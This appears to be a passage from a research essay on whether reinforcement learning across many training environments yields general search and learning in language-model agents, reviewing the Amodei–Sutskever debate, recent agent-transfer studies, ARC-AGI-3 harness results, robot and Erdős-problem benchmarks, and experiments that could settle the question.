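A large enough model could instead learn a separate routine for each environment and recognise which one it is in, as the in-context learners did when they had too few tasks. The transcript also usually resets after each attempt, and training then gives no reward for exploration that would help only on the next attempt.

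### The argument over GPT-2

In *We are near the end of the exponential* (February 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel that he expects reinforcement learning to begin generalizing as pretraining did between GPT-1 and GPT-2. As he remembers it, GPT-1 trained on a narrow collection of fiction, and getting better at predicting that fiction did little for other kinds of text. Models began to generalize when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a broad collection of web pages. He recalled giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression on numbers it had never seen.

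Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is now broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. On this view, developers want enough variety in the environments for the model to generalize. They aren't trying to teach it every skill, just as they didn't collect text to show a model every possible sentence.

The analogy has some gaps. GPT-2 was also much larger than GPT-1 and trained on more text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth. Text on the web was also already varied, whereas somebody has to build each environment or write a program that builds it. Amodei reported that scores rise with the logarithm of training time on a wide range of reinforcement-learning tasks. That is evidence that training works on the kinds of task it includes, but the disagreement is about whether it also helps with other kinds.

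Patel put an objection to him that paraphrased Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, though Patel wasn't sure Sutton would state it this way. A system with the core of human learning wouldn't need separate environments to learn Excel, PowerPoint and a web browser. In this view, companies' building of these environments suggests that their models lack a learning algorithm that people have, and that the companies are scaling the wrong thing.

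Amodei accepted that there is a puzzle in models training on trillions of words when people don't, but he guessed that it doesn't matter. Human brains start with structure that evolution gave them, while a network starts from random weights. He placed pretraining and reinforcement learning somewhere between evolution and a person's own learning, and said that trained models adapt well to new material in a long input. If he is right, the number of environments used to train a model is weak evidence of how general it is. A better test is whether the finished model needs another environment for the next unfamiliar application.

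Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, was more pessimistic when he spoke to Patel a few months earlier, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025). He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career. In this analogy, training a model on more programming problems makes it more like the first student.

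Sutskever also considered the reply that people learn well because evolution prepared them. He finds this plausible for vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But people are also good at learning mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for. He concludes that people probably have a better way of learning, not just a better starting point. He said that making current systems 100 times larger would change them but wouldn't transform everything.

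This is close to the structural reading, although Sutskever didn't name an error floor and said he couldn't discuss the missing principle openly. The one improvement he described in detail was a better value function, a learned estimate of how well an attempt is going. He expects it to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but said developers could get the same results without it, only more slowly. A better value function is therefore not the kind of change the structural reading requires.

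He also suspects that companies choose training environments by taking inspiration from the evaluations they want to do well on. If so, a model could improve on many benchmarks without getting much better at unfamiliar work. A useful experiment therefore has to test the model on held-out environments that the training set wasn't built to resemble.

### More tasks or more sets of rules?

Zhang and colleagues argue that people use "environment scaling" for three different things, which they call trajectory scaling, task scaling and environment scaling. In WebShop, trajectory scaling would mean recording more attempts at the same shopping requests, task scaling would mean writing more requests, and environment scaling would mean changing how the shop works, for example by adding a tool for comparing products or hiding prices until checkout. They argue that the first two strengthen an agent under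 one set of rules, and that only the third trains it to cope when the rules change.

To decide whether two environments really differ, they propose letting an agent probe both and comparing what it sees. Their distance is

$$d(\mathcal{E}, \mathcal{E}') = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, \mathcal{E}),\, P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, \mathcal{E}')\big),$$

where $z_{1:H}$ is the record of observations, actions and feedback over $H$ steps, $D$ measures how different two probability distributions are, and the supremum picks out the probing strategy that tells the environments apart best. Two shops with different code but identical behaviour have a distance of zero, so building the second one adds nothing. This is a sensible minimum, but it is a weak one. Two shops that differ only in the wording of their pages also have a positive distance, although the rules an agent has to learn are the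 same.

The position paper argues for its claim but includes no training experiments. It also concedes that more tasks under fixed rules may be enough for an agent that will always work in one stable setting.

Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) provide the largest test of the distinction in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*. They built a generator, SynthAPI, that separately controls the variety of tools, tasks and the databases behind the tools. They then trained 849 models of four sizes on data drawn from 458,752 tasks, and fitted a formula that predicts how well an agent generalizes from the amount and composition of its training data. As the data budget grew, adding variety in tools and databases became more effective than adding tasks. More complex data also brought larger gains. On four benchmarks, agents trained according to these findings outperformed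 models trained on earlier synthetic data.

This is good evidence for the intermediate view, and it comes from language-model agents instead of linear regression. It also partly fills a gap in the scale reading. Patel complained in February that nobody had published a scaling law for reinforcement learning comparable to the ones for pretraining, and this formula does predict generalization from the training environments. However, every SynthAPI environment consists of tools that operate on databases, so the formula may not extend to a game or a robot.

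*RLVE* (2025) varied the number of environments more directly. Its developers built 400 of them by hand, each of which generates problems and checks the answers with a program. Once the model does well on the current problems, the environment shifts towards harder ones, much as DeepMind's Adaptive Agent trained on tasks at the edge of its ability. This should help because, under the GRPO formula, a model learns as little from a problem it always solves as from one it never solves.

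Training on more environments consistently improved performance on environments outside the training set. Joint training on all 400 also improved language models on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logical reasoning. These effects are in the direction Amodei predicts. But error could fall consistently and still level off well above zero, and the held-out environments shared an important feature with the training ones, since a program could check every answer. Amodei is least certain about tasks that can't be checked this way, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, though he says models already show substantial transfer to them.

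The results from *RLVE* also seem to conflict with those of Zhu and colleagues, whose agents sometimes got worse as they trained on more types of environment. Zhu and colleagues used images and a fixed compute budget, which could explain the difference.

### What transfers from a single environment?

Studies with very few training environments show that results can differ widely between grades of novelty. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on one environment at a time. The environments were WebShop, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items from Minecraft), ALFWorld (household chores described in text) and BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world).

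The models generalized well within an environment. Training only on WebShop's easier tasks raised the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on the hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. Transfer between environments was much weaker. The table shows the larger model's average score in each environment, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
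| Nothing (starting model) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

The model gained an average of about 41 points in the environment it had trained on and 3.44 in the others. The smaller model gained about 51 and 3.32, respectively, so more than doubling the number of parameters made almost no difference to transfer.

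More than half of the 3.44 gain comes from BabyAI, which lists the valid actions at every step. Average scores on SearchQA and ALFWorld didn't improve after training on other environments. Xi and colleagues suggest that these two are hard to transfer to because they accept only exactly correct actions and give little feedback. ALFWorld, for example, answers every invalid action with "Nothing happens."

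Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, the largest gain from transfer, plausibly because both environments involve searching. In an example that Xi and colleagues examined, the untrained agent pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar, whereas the agent trained on SearchQA searched for the key details. Writing search queries is a useful skill that carried over to new rules, but it is not a general search procedure.

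Xi and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on two environments in turn and tested it on the other three. Training on WebShop alone raised the TextCraft score by 7.1 points, and training on BabyAI afterward brought the gain to 15.6 points. But training on BabyAI after TextCraft cut the WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0. Order also mattered, since training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than the reverse order.

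These results fit Sutskever's complaint about narrow training, but they are not strong evidence for a structural limit. No agent in the transfer tests had trained on more than two environments, and the models are small by current standards. Amodei could reasonably say that an agent trained on one or two environments is like GPT-1, which was trained only on fiction.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax*, by Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta, examines which training environments do the least harm to performance in other environments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on one of four environments and tested it on the other three. The four were WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory.

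One set of runs started from a version of the model already trained to imitate example attempts in three of the environments. In these runs, all 12 scores outside the training environment fell, so "better generalization" here means a smaller drop. For example, after training on ALFWorld, success there rose by 60.6 points, while success on SciWorld fell from 18.0% to 10.0%.

Xi and colleagues found small gains where Liu and colleagues found losses, possibly because they started with different models. The models in the first study hadn't been trained as agents in these environments, so any environment could teach them basic habits such as producing a valid action. A model that already had those habits would gain less from the training and could forget more of what it had learned.

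Liu and colleagues ranked the four environments by how well training on each preserved the other scores. They compared this ranking with the amount of text in each observation and the average number of steps per attempt, counting each failed attempt as 50 steps, the maximum.

| Training environment | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt | Rank for preserving other scores |
|---|---|---|---|
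| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 1 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 2 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 4 |

The two best environments had long observations and long attempts. Realism didn't explain the ranking. ALFWorld resembles SciWorld much more than Sokoban does, but the model trained on Sokoban kept a higher SciWorld score, 13.0% against 10.0%. With only four environments, many other properties would match the ranking equally well, and Liu and colleagues call this part of their evidence indicative.

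They then changed one of the two properties to test its effect. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant text to the observations, such as a remark that the wall is blue, without changing the rules or goals. For the model that started from imitation training and was then trained on WebShop, scores rose from 17.0% to 25.8% on ALFWorld, from 9.0% to 11.8% on Sokoban, and from 13.8% to 15.5% on SciWorld. The added text also raised the combined score outside the training environment in all five of the other combinations of starting model and training environment they tried, although three individual scores fell.

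This complicates the position paper's argument, because the added text changed neither the rules nor the tasks and still improved performance under other rules. Perhaps the text kept the model from relying on the exact form of the observations. Part of what looks like a failure to learn new rules may then be a failure to ignore irrelevant details, though the position paper may still be right that new sets of rules are necessary for an agent that adapts to anything.

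Written reasoning had a larger effect. Liu and colleagues trained some models to give their actions directly and others to think in writing first. The two did about equally well in several training environments, and on ALFWorld the direct version of one model reached 77.0%, compared with 73.0% for the version that reasoned. The differences could be much larger outside the training environment. A model trained on ALFWorld solved 30.5% of WebShop tasks with reasoning and 1.0% without. Models trained on WebShop were an exception, since they did better on Sokoban without reasoning. As in the graph experiments, scores on familiar tasks did little to predict how far two methods would differ on unfamiliar ones. The improvement also came from changing the method without adding environments, as the structural reading predicts.

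### Rewarding the model for learning across attempts

Unlike these training set-ups, ORBIT, the method in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, rewards a model for exploring now and succeeding later. Lin, Zhu and colleagues gave a model three attempts at each game and kept the transcript of earlier attempts in its input. The reward covered all three attempts, so a failed first attempt could still lead to a reward if it revealed something useful.

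They trained Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, on five games: Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, Blackjack, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a pattern to discover. They held out two other games for testing. In the maze, the model saw only the squares around it and had nine moves per attempt. In Mastermind, it had three guesses per attempt at a hidden sequence. For comparison, they trained a model on the same five games but rewarded it for each attempt separately. The table gives the success rates on the third attempt.

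| Model | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22% | 27% |
| Single-attempt training | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

The model trained with ORBIT improved from one attempt to the next, while the model given single-attempt training levelled off or got worse. After failing the first maze attempt, the ORBIT model visited an average of 4.69 new squares on the second, compared with 4.11 for single-attempt training and 1.64 for the starting model. In one transcript, the ORBIT model summarised the two routes that had failed and chose a third, which reached the goal.

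The training games and the amount of optimization were the same in both cases, so the change in objective probably explains ORBIT's advantage. This supports the structural reading's claim that objectives matter, since the usual objective left the models much worse at learning from experience. Larger models also did better, mainly on the third attempt, when Lin and colleagues compared versions with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. On the first attempt, the largest model sometimes did worse, perhaps because it was exploring more. The 14-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.2, then a leading OpenAI model, on the two held-out games.

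ORBIT can't show what training on more environments would do, because every version trained on the same five. One of its test games, Mastermind, also resembles Wordle, a training game. Both require the player to infer a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess, so an agent that learned to narrow down the possibilities in Wordle would have a head start in Mastermind. None of the training games involves finding a route, so the result in the maze may be the better measure of general learning. The advantage over single-attempt training was smaller there, at 10 points.

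### Does the training teach a skill or bring it out?

As with ORBIT's test games, a language model has probably read about shopping and household chores before it enters any environment. Reinforcement learning may therefore only make it use skills it already had, an effect usually called elicitation. Sutskever told Patel that it is hard to work out how a model relies on its pretraining data. When a model succeeds in a held-out environment, the skill may have come from pretraining text rather than from the training environments.

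GRPO is likely to elicit abilities the model already has, because it can reinforce a successful attempt only after the model has made one. When Liu and colleagues were looking for a starting point for their experiments, Llama-3.1-8B at first almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld. Twenty steps of reinforcement learning, with 16 tasks per step and eight attempts per task, raised its WebShop success rate to 34.4%. Those 2,560 attempts are few for learning to shop from scratch, so the model probably knew most of what it needed and had to learn the right format for its actions.

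In SciWorld, the model's success rate stayed near zero even after extensive reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues therefore had it imitate expert demonstrations first, which raised its score to 18.0%. Reinforcement learning on SciWorld then added 20.2 points, so it helped there only after imitation had produced some initial successes.

Even a huge improvement can come from elicitation. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

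$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Before training, the larger Qwen2.5 model solved 26.6% of ALFWorld tasks per attempt. After training, it solved about 92%. If every task were equally hard, the model before training would also have solved about 92% of them at least once in eight attempts. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower. Still, the rise from 27% to 92% doesn't by itself prove that the model can now do anything it never did before.

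The same question arises for ORBIT. Its model trained for only 100 optimization steps, on five games without mazes, and the text it had already learned from surely included the idea of exploring a maze without repeating failed routes. The games seem more likely to have taught the model to apply this idea than to have taught it the idea itself.

If pretraining supplied a broad ability to search and reinforcement learning made the model use it reliably, the resulting system would still be general. Amodei treats both stages as one process of training on ever broader data, so he could accept that reinforcement learning elicits an existing ability. But the benefit of more environments would shrink as the model approached the best it could already do in many attempts. Further progress would then depend on better pretraining or on demonstrations, as in SciWorld.

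Defenders of reinforcement learning can answer that training in one environment may produce the first successes in another, which can then be reinforced. A long chain of environments could therefore lead a model to skills it never showed at the start. The large gain from SearchQA to WebShop makes this credible for related environments. To test it properly, researchers would need tasks that the starting model never solves in thousands of attempts, and would have to train it only on other environments. Programs that generate games with invented rules could provide such tasks, since no pretraining text would describe those rules.

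### How unfamiliar is a new environment?

Two environments can differ in name and subject but look much the same to an agent. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes several systems that add tasks and scenarios within one kind of environment. One of them, AgentScaler, treats every tool call as reading from or writing to a database. A travel agency and a hospital built this way would have different tools and records, but an agent that had learned to look up, check and update a record would know most of what it needed in both.

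Researchers don't agree on how to count such environments. Zhang and colleagues give EnvScaler, a program that builds tool environments, as an example of adding new sets of rules, while the survey lists it among programs that vary the scenarios within a shared kind of environment. So saying that an agent was trained on 1,000 environments, or tested on an unseen one, means little without saying how the environments differ.

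A shared interface between training and test tasks can inflate the measured transfer. *ORBIT* used the same three-attempt format in training and testing, with a prompt telling the model to use what it had learned in earlier attempts. The comparison model had practised only single attempts, so some of ORBIT's advantage could come from experience with the format. That wouldn't explain all of it, because the model still had to discover different things in each game.

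An unfamiliar interface can also hide an ability that did transfer. Xi and colleagues attribute the fall in WebShop scores after BabyAI training to the model's dependence on BabyAI's lists of valid actions. WebShop didn't provide such lists, and the model failed to choose valid actions there. In Sokoban, Liu and colleagues first showed the puzzle as a grid of symbols, and reinforcement learning produced no meaningful improvement. When they gave the coordinates of the walls, boxes and player instead, they got large gains. The rules of the puzzle were the same both times, so the first result alone would have understated what the model could learn.

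An experiment could separate the two effects by changing the rules and the interface independently. One test would keep WebShop's rules but rename its tools and rearrange its pages. Another would keep the names and pages but change what the actions do, so that adding a product to the basket might remove the previous one. An agent that fails only the first test depends on a particular format, while one that fails only the second has memorised how a particular world works. To pass the second test, an agent with a general procedure would have to detect from the shop's responses that the rules had changed.

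## What does each reading predict for future frontier systems?

Supporters of either reading can explain most results after the fact, so the table lists what each reading predicts for future frontier models (the most capable ones at any given time) as developers add tasks, parameters and computing power. The last column gives the intermediate view.

| | Scale reading | Structural reading | Intermediate view |
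|---|---|---|---|
| Error on wholly new task families | Keeps falling towards zero | Levels off above zero until the design changes | Falls when developers add tasks unlike the old ones |
| New environment for each new skill | Less and less necessary | Still necessary for skills unlike the trained ones | Necessary for each new kind of skill |
| Examples needed to learn a new task | Fall to the number people need, or below it | Stay well above that number on unfamiliar tasks | Depend on how close the task is to training |
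| Dependence on the harness | Shrinks as models improve | Stays large | No clear prediction |
| Pattern of progress | Smooth, in step with training | Flat stretches that end when someone changes the design | Gains follow changes in the training data |

Only the first row follows directly from the definitions. The structural entry in the third row comes from critics such as Sutskever, who thinks people have a better way of learning. The definitions don't imply it, because a network could have an error floor and still learn the tasks it can do from very few examples. In the harness row, a score that jumps when someone changes the harness fits the structural reading easily, since the harness counts as part of the design, whereas a supporter of scale should expect a good enough model to cope with a poor harness.

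### The scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation. The games come without instructions, so the player has to try the controls, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a way to win. Winning in fewer actions earns a higher score. People can solve all of the games. When the set launched on 25 March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%, after a rescoring in April (ARC Prize, 2026).

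Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose slowly at first. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a copy of ARC Prize's posts from around the start of June, gives a best score of 1.5%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.6 Sol's official score as 7.8%. ARC Prize reports the two large increases in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Harness | Score |
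|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Standard | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1 June | Standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By late July | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | Standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

This is strong evidence against a low fixed ceiling. If something in the design of frontier models held them near 1% on unfamiliar games in the spring, it was gone by September. Changes in the test itself explain little. ARC Prize reworded its standard prompt around June to invite models to carry notes forward, and it didn't retest the six earlier models because of the cost. But Opus 4.8, the first model tested after the change, scored only 1.5%. The Opus 5 score may understate the model's ability, since ARC Prize had time to test it at only one reasoning setting.

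Astra also needed little experience of each game. Using the Provider Adapter at its maximum reasoning setting, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median among people who finished the level, from a pool of about 500 members of the public. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that an AI might need substantially more actions than a person even in games it solved. This expectation, which was close to the structural entry in the table's third row, was wrong for these games.

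An action count leaves out thinking, though. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the hidden set in June. A person's attempt cost ARC Prize about $13, plus $5 for finishing. Astra may have replaced trial and error on the board with a great deal of trial and error in its reasoning. The count also leaves out all of Astra's earlier training, and Sutskever's comparison with people was about training.

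### How much came from the harness?

The two harnesses differ in what a model can remember. The standard one passes on only the notes the model writes between moves. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier requests and uses compaction, which condenses long conversations so that they still fit in the input. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% under the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none", which is still higher than its score under the standard harness at maximum effort.

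OpenAI had already found the same thing with the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings are retained reasoning and compaction. With both enabled, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level in the official harness. Its weights were the same with and without them, so the low official score was partly a memory problem, much like that of the LSTM whose state was too small for it to learn in context.

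These results fit both entries in the harness row. The best model still depended very heavily on the harness, as the structural reading predicts. But the standard harness barely changed after June while scores on it rose from 1.5% to 62.7%, so newer models also performed better despite the same poor memory.

Harnesses that outsiders build vary even more. On the public sample games, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists entries from May 2026 scoring 5.2%, 38.1% and 63.1%. They used different tools and spent different amounts, so the spread doesn't measure the harness alone. An April entry, the Human Intelligence Harness, reached 95.3% because people had put as much of their own intelligence as they could into the software. A high score on known games can therefore come from search that people did beforehand.

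It is harder to tell whether progress was smooth. The percentage scores jump in July, but steady improvement can produce a jump when a game has several stages. A model that passes each of six levels with probability 0.4 finishes the game 0.4% of the time. At 0.9 per level, it finishes 53% of the time. ARC Prize also noticed that once a frontier model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do, which would also make scores climb abruptly. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, calls the result a "meaningful step change", but that describes the size of the improvement, and its cause could still have been gradual.

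### Why task variety can't take the credit yet

The models in the table come from two companies and probably differ from one another in size, training data, training method and memory all at once. The companies don't publish enough to separate the effects of these differences. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) summarises the training section of Google's latest model card as the usual variety of data sources and typical types of method. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of pure deep learning, called Astra impressive and took its symbolic notes about the games as support for his view that AI needs explicit models of the world. He also complained that outsiders don't know how the system works. If Astra's ability came from a new component and not from more environments, that would support the structural reading, but nobody outside OpenAI can check.

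The games may not have been a new family for Astra either. ARC Prize keeps the test games hidden and states that its donors, some of which are AI laboratories, get no privileged access to them. But the public samples show what the games are like, and people and programs had played more than a million games by the time of ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. A laboratory could have built thousands of similar games for training without seeing any of the hidden ones. The hidden games would then be new tasks from a trained family, or at most a new region of it. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this, but it can't be ruled out.

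The earlier ARC benchmarks show why the pattern of scores isn't enough. In March 2025, ARC Prize (2025) introduced ARC-AGI-2, a set of static puzzles on which language models without extended reasoning scored 0% and reasoning systems scored only single digits. It wrote that the gaps the benchmark exposes "do not spontaneously emerge" from scaling up, evidently meaning that scaling up doesn't close them. By July 2026, Opus 5 scored 90.4%. That score doesn't refute the structural claim, because models had changed in more than scale. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) singles out refinement loops, in which a system repeatedly proposes an answer, checks it and revises it, as the design change of 2025. On the first ARC benchmark, programmed search over hand-written operations had reached about 20%, and the jump to 53.5% in 2024 came with test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on the examples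 of each test puzzle. Each of these advances coincided with both a design change and larger or better-trained models. ARC Prize specified neither a floor nor a fixed design in its claim, so no score could have refuted it.

The games are also narrow. ARC Prize notes that their rules never involve chance and that every goal is closed-ended. It doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

### Robots and open mathematics problems

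In November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis released a benchmark in which language models write code to control a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, while separate software keeps it balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself before being tested in scenes with new layouts and lighting. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which had nearly perfected the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, scored 46.1 out of 100 on these very different tasks. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71.0.

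The models' skills were much more uneven than the average suggests. All nine got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, but none put any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes. Grasping was the usual obstacle. Route planning transferred to the robot but finger control didn't, as we'd expect if a skill transfers only when training contained something like it. But the models presumably had little practice at controlling fingers by writing code, so a supporter of scale can fairly answer that nobody has tried adding such practice to their training.

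The software around the model mattered here too. In a separate experiment, a group called Robocurve had GPT-6 or a later Astra model (the report doesn't give the version) stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. With the original controls, it succeeded in five of ten attempts. After the researchers let it set movement speeds and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Someone who saw only the first result might have blamed the model for the failures.

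These tests are more useful now that ARC-AGI-3 has little left to measure. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports scores for office, legal and coding work but none for ARC-AGI-3.

Mathematics offers problems that are hard for everyone. In September, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of that August. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main catalogue of such problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models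 solved none.

A supporter of scale would say that the low score mostly reflects the budget. Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets, which brought Astra's total to five problems. The three additional solutions cost between $363 and $1,384 each, so the $300 limit would have stopped all three before they finished. Writing in Lean also adds work. An 18-page proof of an earlier Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines to formalize, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite. The problems have since been solved quickly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month.

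A supporter of the structural reading would point to the other 63 problems, none of which Astra solved in 172 attempts. Spending on all attempts passed $220,000. The October solutions count against this view only if OpenAI got them by scaling up the same design, and outsiders can't tell whether it did.

Both readings are consistent with the result, since they disagree about unfamiliar tasks rather than difficult ones. Proving theorems in Lean is probably a familiar kind of task for a frontier model, even when the particular theorem is new, so five solutions don't establish that a system can search in a domain unlike anything in its training. Failure on these problems doesn't show that a system lacks general search either. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, and generations of mathematicians, who can certainly search, also failed on these problems.

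### Experiments that could decide

A fair test needs held-out families that are fixed before training starts. An outside body could write them, publish a digital fingerprint of the files to prove that it didn't edit them later, and hand them over only after training. Epoch's benchmark already does part of this. A model whose training data ended before August 2026 can't have read a solution to any of the 68 problems, and for later models Epoch can leave out whatever people had solved by then. But a laboratory could still train on thousands of similar theorems, so the held-out families would have to be secret as well as new. Some should also change the rules while keeping a familiar interface, to separate the effect of unfamiliar rules from that of an unfamiliar interface.

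Researchers would then plot the held-out error against the number of training families. They'd need a wide range. Suppose that error with $F$ families follows one of these two invented curves:

$$E_{\text{no floor}} = F^{-0.25}, \qquad E_{\text{floor}} = 0.1 + 1.13\,F^{-0.387}.$$

| Training families | Error, no floor | Error, floor at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 56% |
| 100 | 32% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 18% |
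| 10,000 | 10% | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 3% | 11% |

Up to 1,000 families, the curves are never more than three percentage points apart, and ordinary noise could hide the difference. At a million families, they differ by a factor of three. Published experiments with language-model agents have used at most a few thousand environments, many of them similar to one another, so their results don't show which reading is correct.

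Every point on one curve should use the same amount of computing power. Otherwise adding families also adds training, and nobody can tell which one helped. But a fixed budget also spreads training more thinly as families are added, as in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues. The remedy is to draw the whole curve at several budgets and take the lowest error on each,

$$E^*(C) = \min_F E(F, C),$$

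where $C$ is the budget. The scale reading forbids an $E^*$ that stays level through an agreed number of tenfold increases in $C$, and the structural reading forbids one below its named floor while the design stays the same. The intermediate view forbids equal errors from two training sets of the same size when one consists of near-duplicates and the other is varied.

The last kind of experiment gives the same tasks to designs that differ in one respect. ARC Prize's comparison of harnesses comes close, but the adapter adds both retained reasoning and compaction. Four runs would separate their effects: one with neither feature, two with one feature each, and one with both. *Continual Harness* (Karten) compared two complete harnesses on the 25 public games, using the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and matched interfaces. The model therefore can't explain any difference in results, but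 the harnesses themselves may differ in many ways.

Repeating a comparison like this at several model sizes would be more informative. If scale is enough, the gap between a good design and a poor one should close as both grow. If the gap stays the same or widens, size isn't replacing the missing component. The small transformers that reasoned in internal vectors instead of words are an obvious candidate for this test, because they had a clear advantage on longer paths and nobody has compared them with ordinary transformers at frontier scale.

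### Where the search takes place

A model that passes all these tests might search in any of several places. It can search in its weights, during a single pass through the network, as the small transformers did when they merged sets of reachable vertices. It can search in its written reasoning, by writing down a possibility, following it and backtracking. Or it can write a program to do the search.

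Astra has done at least the last of these. When ARC Prize let it run code, in a more elaborate harness called PRO-LONG, it built tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle the combat rules and predict where the patrols would move, then used another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first milestone prize for open-source entries to Tufa Labs for The Duck, a small language model that also plays by writing and running Python. The search inside such a program may be a textbook algorithm. The model contributes a description of an unfamiliar game that is accurate enough for the algorithm to work on, and this may well be the harder part.

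Software can also search without any learning. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a solver with no neural network that looks for short programs that explain a puzzle's examples. With help from hand-written pattern-matchers, it scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that training produced the search.

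Without outside code, it is much harder to tell whether a model searches in its weights or in its writing. Astra's 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none" doesn't establish that it searched in its weights, because it could presumably still write notes between moves. ARC Prize also couldn't read the hidden reasoning in the adapter runs. Researchers could run tests in which the model may write only its next action, and compare its accuracy on games that need long and short plans. If accuracy fell sharply only on the games that need long plans, the model had probably been doing most of its long search in writing.

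### Consequences for alignment

If scale is enough, general search could arise without anyone planning it, because developers would add environments to improve a product and a search procedure would be the most efficient way to do well in all of them. It could also arise suddenly. Kirsch and colleagues' in-context learners spent tens of thousands of training steps on a plateau before they generalized.

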